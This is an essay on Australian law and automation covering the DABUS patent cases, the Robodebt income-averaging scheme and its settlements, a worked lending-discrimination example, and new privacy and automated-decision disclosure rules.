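Stephen Thaler tested in the Australian courts the narrower question of whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law. In 2019 he filed a patent application for a food container and related devices, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The patent regulations require an applicant to name the inventor, and the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that a machine did not qualify. Thaler sought the patent for himself rather than for DABUS, on the ground that he owned the machine and therefore what it produced.

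Thaler at first won in the Federal Court of Australia. In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach held that an AI system can be an inventor. He reasoned that "inventor", like other words for someone or something that performs an action, can describe a thing as well as a person. He also thought that some otherwise patentable inventions have no human inventor in any realistic sense, and that nothing in the Patents Act excluded them. But he held that only a human or another legal person could own a patent.

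Jones and Yazbek (2021), in *The rise of the machines*, reported an argument that accepting machines as inventors would move AI towards legal personhood. They thought Justice Beach's ruling came close to accepting that an AI system could own what it creates, but that reads too much into the ruling, given what he said about ownership.

In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously reversed his decision. They relied mainly on section 15 of the Patents Act, which allows a patent to be granted to the inventor or to someone whose entitlement comes from the inventor. They read "inventor" in that section as a natural person, so anyone else's entitlement must originate with a human. They found support in patent law's long-standing assumption that patents reward human ingenuity. A machine also has no legal identity, so it cannot transfer an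 invention to its owner. In November 2022, the High Court refused Thaler permission to appeal.

People may still be able to patent inventions made with AI after this decision. Both sides had agreed that DABUS was the inventor and that Thaler was not, so the court never examined whether a human had contributed enough to qualify. The judges stressed that this is a question of law and remained undecided. They also left it to lawmakers to consider whether to redefine "inventor" and who should then receive the patent, such as the machine's owner, the software's developer or perhaps the person who supplied the data. They thought these questions needed attention "with some urgency". In the meantime, applicants have a strong incentive to find a human contribution and describe it carefully.

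### Whether a machine deserves moral standing

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for its own sake. This is largely separate from whether it can own property or be named on a patent application. A company can own a building without anyone believing it can suffer, while many people think animals have moral standing even though the law generally treats them as property. A parliament could therefore let a robot hold a bank account for practical reasons without deciding whether it has interests of its own.

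Chesterman distinguishes these practical reasons from the claim that an entity deserves recognition. He thinks neither currently justifies personhood for AI, although governments are free to grant it. On the moral claim, he warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the temptation to treat a machine as a moral agent because it behaves socially. For example, a delivery robot that apologises after knocking someone down has not shown that it feels sorry. This doesn't rule out a machine ever having interests, but a court can decide who pays for the person's injuries without settling that question.

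## Automated decisions, discrimination and privacy

Guihot and Bennett Moses give automated decision-making and privacy a chapter each, but neither edition has a separate chapter on discrimination. Neither Chng nor Korpela mentions discrimination, so it is unclear where the book covers it. Robodebt, Australia's best-known case of automated decision-making, ended about five months before the first edition came out.

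### How Robodebt produced false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare. The amount a person could receive depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. According to the summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the system divided the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

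Suppose a woman has no work for the first half of a year and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. She reports her income correctly and owes nothing. Assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. The system would average her earnings over 26 fortnights, giving $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce her benefit by $450. It would therefore calculate that the government had overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, a debt of $5,850.

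Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement, said it should have been obvious that many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

When the system flagged a discrepancy, the person had to explain it. If they did not, the government treated the discrepancy as a debt and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

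### The litigation and the Royal Commission

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the later Royal Commission's finding that in late 2014, before the Robodebt scheme began, the social services department's lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would not change. The tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions then rejected averaging in many cases, but the government continued the scheme.

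In November 2019 the government announced it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Lawyers filed a class action the same month, and in a separate test case, Amato v Commonwealth, the government conceded that such a debt was invalid. The class action settled for $112 million on top of the refunds, and Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He thought most people whose money the government had taken had a good claim to recover it, because the government had no right to keep it. He considered the negligence claims weak and doubted the government had owed a duty of care. He also saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful.

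The Royal Commission, which began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023, changed that. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It also published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the 2021 settlement. They wanted to allege misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires an official to have known, or not cared, both that an act was unlawful and that it would probably cause harm.

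The government agreed to pay up to another $548.5 million, and Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Most people whose money the government recovered can take $1,750 without proving loss, or apply for an individual assessment and possibly receive much more. People who developed a psychiatric illness after a death that a false debt contributed to can also claim. Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

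### A failure without AI

In *Anti-corruption (and mismanagement) in the Age of AI and Algocracy*, Hill (2024) notes that the Robodebt algorithm "was not even AI". It carried out a calculation that officials had chosen, and a clerk with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. The computer let officials repeat the calculation hundreds of thousands of times without first checking anyone's payslips.

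A statute that applied only to AI, such as the EU AI Act, would therefore probably not have covered the largest failure of automated government in Australian history. This is good evidence for Bennett Moses's view that lawmakers should start with the problem instead of the technology.

Robodebt is harder to use as evidence that existing law is enough. The law was clear, and the government's lawyers had read it correctly before the scheme started. But winning at the tribunal usually cancelled only that person's debt, and the tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level welfare decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish the significant ones, and that the welfare agency alert senior officials to cases with wider legal implications.

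### Rules for automated government decisions

Many federal laws already let officials use computers to make decisions. The UNSW Allens Hub submission lists 18, including the main statute on administering social security. Under a typical provision, in the Therapeutic Goods Act, the head of the health department can arrange for a computer program to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. Such a provision could not have made Robodebt lawful, because a computer's decisions, like an official's, must follow the formula that parliament wrote.

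Some of these laws refer to whether the program is "functioning correctly". That test works for a program that applies fixed rules, but a learned model may do exactly what its developers intended and still make mistakes. If a model is right 95% of the time and decides 100,000 cases, it will get about 5,000 wrong without malfunctioning. Bennett Moses and her colleagues wanted the law to distinguish between a program that does not meet its specifications and one that makes mistakes. They also wanted systems to generate explanations that match officials' duty to give reasons, and wanted to stop departments from signing contracts that keep crucial parts of a system secret.

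The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, in which people could seek review of decisions and independent experts could inspect the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for bias. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted both recommendations at least in principle, but it promised only to consider the framework and the auditing body.

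Progress since then has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government put the Attorney-General in charge of the framework in July 2026. For now, agencies have guidance such as *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal bills. The note advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision.

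On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to make safeguards mandatory. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. People would learn when a computer had determined an outcome, and officials could override it. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website, the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was developing its own safeguards. The Attorney-General's Department was still consulting on them.

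Agencies have kept automating in the meantime. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the employment department would resume some of its most severe automated penalties for people on welfare. The department had begun suspending penalties more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply social security policy properly. It said it was making the necessary IT changes and improving training, but welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

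### A lending model that leaves out sex

A person denied a loan by a private bank cannot rely on the rules for government decisions, but discrimination law may help. Australia has separate federal statutes on race, sex, disability and age, as well as state laws. The Sex Discrimination Act 1984 covers loans and distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a woman less favourably than a man in similar circumstances because of her sex, or because of a characteristic that women generally have. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition, requirement or practice that disadvantages women, even if it applies to everyone, unless it is reasonable in the circumstances.

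Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan. The bank has removed sex from its model, but the model uses gaps in employment. Of the women, 400 have had a long gap, often to care for a baby, compared with 100 of the men. The model approves 80% of applicants without a gap and 30% of applicants with one, regardless of sex.

| | Approved without a gap | Approved with a gap | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
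| 1,000 women | 480 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 600 (60%) |
| 1,000 men | 720 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 750 (75%) |

The bank treats women and men with an employment gap the same, yet women as a group do much worse. Removing sex as a variable did not prevent this because an employment gap partly indicates a person's sex. Removing the gap as well might not help much if the model could use other variables that differ between women and men, such as occupation or working hours.

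A woman the bank rejects would probably fail to prove direct discrimination. The model would have given a man with the same history the same score, and it would be hard to call an employment gap a characteristic that women generally have when 60% of the women in the example have not had one.

An indirect discrimination claim suits her better. She would first complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, which tries to settle disputes, and could then go to court. In court, she would have to identify the condition or practice, perhaps the penalty for employment gaps or the use of the model itself, and prove that it disadvantages women. To do so, she would need the approval rates for women and men, but she knows only her own result. If the bank deleted its records of applicants' sex to avoid direct discrimination, it may not know the rates either.

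If she proves the disadvantage, the bank has to prove that its practice is reasonable. The court considers how serious the disadvantage is, whether the bank could feasibly reduce it and whether it is proportionate to the bank's aim. Suppose 300 of the women and 20 of the men with gaps had taken parental leave and returned to work. Suppose also that they repay their loans as reliably as people without gaps. If the bank stopped counting parental leave as a gap, it would approve 75% of women and 76% of men. Such an easy change would make the original model hard to defend. But if people with every kind of gap defaulted more often, the bank would have a better case. Indirect race discrimination is harder to establish, because under the Racial Discrimination Act the claimant must prove that the requirement was unreasonable.

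Bennett Moses and her colleagues argued in the UNSW Allens Hub submission that lawmakers wrote these statutes mainly with human hostility and the limits of human thinking in mind, so the statutes miss many cases of bias from "bad models". The scholars expected organisations to delete protected variables without removing the unequal result, and then to argue that relying on a generally useful system was reasonable even if it was biased.

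This is a fair description of how a bank might behave, but it understates the law's scope. A claimant does not have to prove hostility for direct or indirect discrimination, and the rules on indirect discrimination are meant for practices that look neutral. The Act covers the lending model. The main problems are that the claimant has no access to the evidence and that nobody has to check for unequal results before she complains.

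To deal with both problems, the scholars wanted discrimination law to set out what testing an organisation must do when it bases decisions about people on inferences from data. They also wanted to reduce the incentive to delete protected variables, because testers need those variables to measure unequal results. The testing duty would apply to ordinary statistics as well as AI. A bank that had to test its model would probably discover the difference between 60% and 75% before it rejected anyone. Lawmakers would still have to decide how large a difference is acceptable. A bank that recorded applicants' sex for testing would also need to keep those records away from the staff and software making the decisions.

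### Data ownership and the right to sue

According to Chng's review for SCL, the book rejects the idea that people own their data under Australian law. In Breen v Williams (1996), the High Court similarly held that a patient did not own the information in her doctor's medical records and had no general right to see them. Parliament later gave patients a right of access through the Privacy Act, but did not make them owners of the information.

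That approach has practical advantages. A bank's record of a loan concerns both the bank and the borrower, so it is unclear which would own it. An owner could also sign away all rights to the data in one contract, as people do when they accept an app's terms without reading them. But people who do not own their data depend on parliament for adequate rights, and parliament has been slow to provide them.

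Australia's delay in creating a right to sue for invasion of privacy suggests that the constant monitoring Korpela mentions is not enough to keep the law up to date. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended the right in 2008 and again in 2014, but Parliament did not create it until the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. It took effect on 10 June 2025.

A person can now sue someone who intrudes on their private life or misuses information about them. The person suing must have had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the invasion must have been serious and either intentional or reckless. The public interest in protecting their privacy must outweigh any competing public interest, such as free expression. They do not have to prove financial loss. Because carelessness is not enough, a company whose chatbot accidentally reveals a customer's medical history may have a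 defence that a company knowingly selling the history would not have.

Early use of the right had little to do with AI. In Kurraba Group v Williams (2025), one of the first cases, the New South Wales District Court granted a temporary injunction to a property developer and its chief executive against a man campaigning against them. The right may be more useful against stalkers and people who publish intimate information than against companies that process millions of records, because the invasion of each person's privacy by such a company may not be serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

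### The duty to disclose automated decisions

The same Act creates a duty to disclose automated decisions, starting on 10 December 2026. The *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the national privacy regulator, sets out three conditions for the duty to apply: an organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it; the decision could reasonably be expected to affect a person's rights or interests significantly; and the program uses personal information about that person. The duty covers federal agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million, and some smaller businesses.

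The term "computer program" includes software with fixed rules as well as AI, so the duty would have covered Robodebt. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* warns businesses that the duty can apply even if a person makes the final decision. A bank, for example, could not avoid it simply by having an employee approve the model's recommendation.

However, the organisation only has to state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or help to make. Under this duty, the government could have written in 2015 that a program used income records to identify welfare debts. It would not have had to mention averaging, which people needed to know about to challenge their debts. The bank in the lending example could disclose that it used employment history without revealing how much a gap counted. Neither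 would have to notify anyone individually, explain a particular decision or let the person affected contest it.

Bennett Moses and her colleagues said in 2023 that notice alone would be inadequate. Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia's privacy law has required the organisations it covers not only to notify people of significant automated decisions, but also to explain on request how they use automation and let people ask for human intervention.

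Even basic disclosure would improve on current practice in the federal government. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* describes a review of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions. Only 17% disclosed doing so in the information they must publish about their work. For 74%, the OAIC could not tell whether they used automation.

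The regulator has also begun to use its stronger powers, announcing its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December 2026 (OAIC 2026). These are quicker than taking an organisation to court. But the 2024 Act left out several changes that Bennett Moses's group had wanted, including a general requirement to handle personal information fairly and reasonably, and an end to the exemption for most small businesses. The government's next round of privacy reform was still in draft in late 2026.
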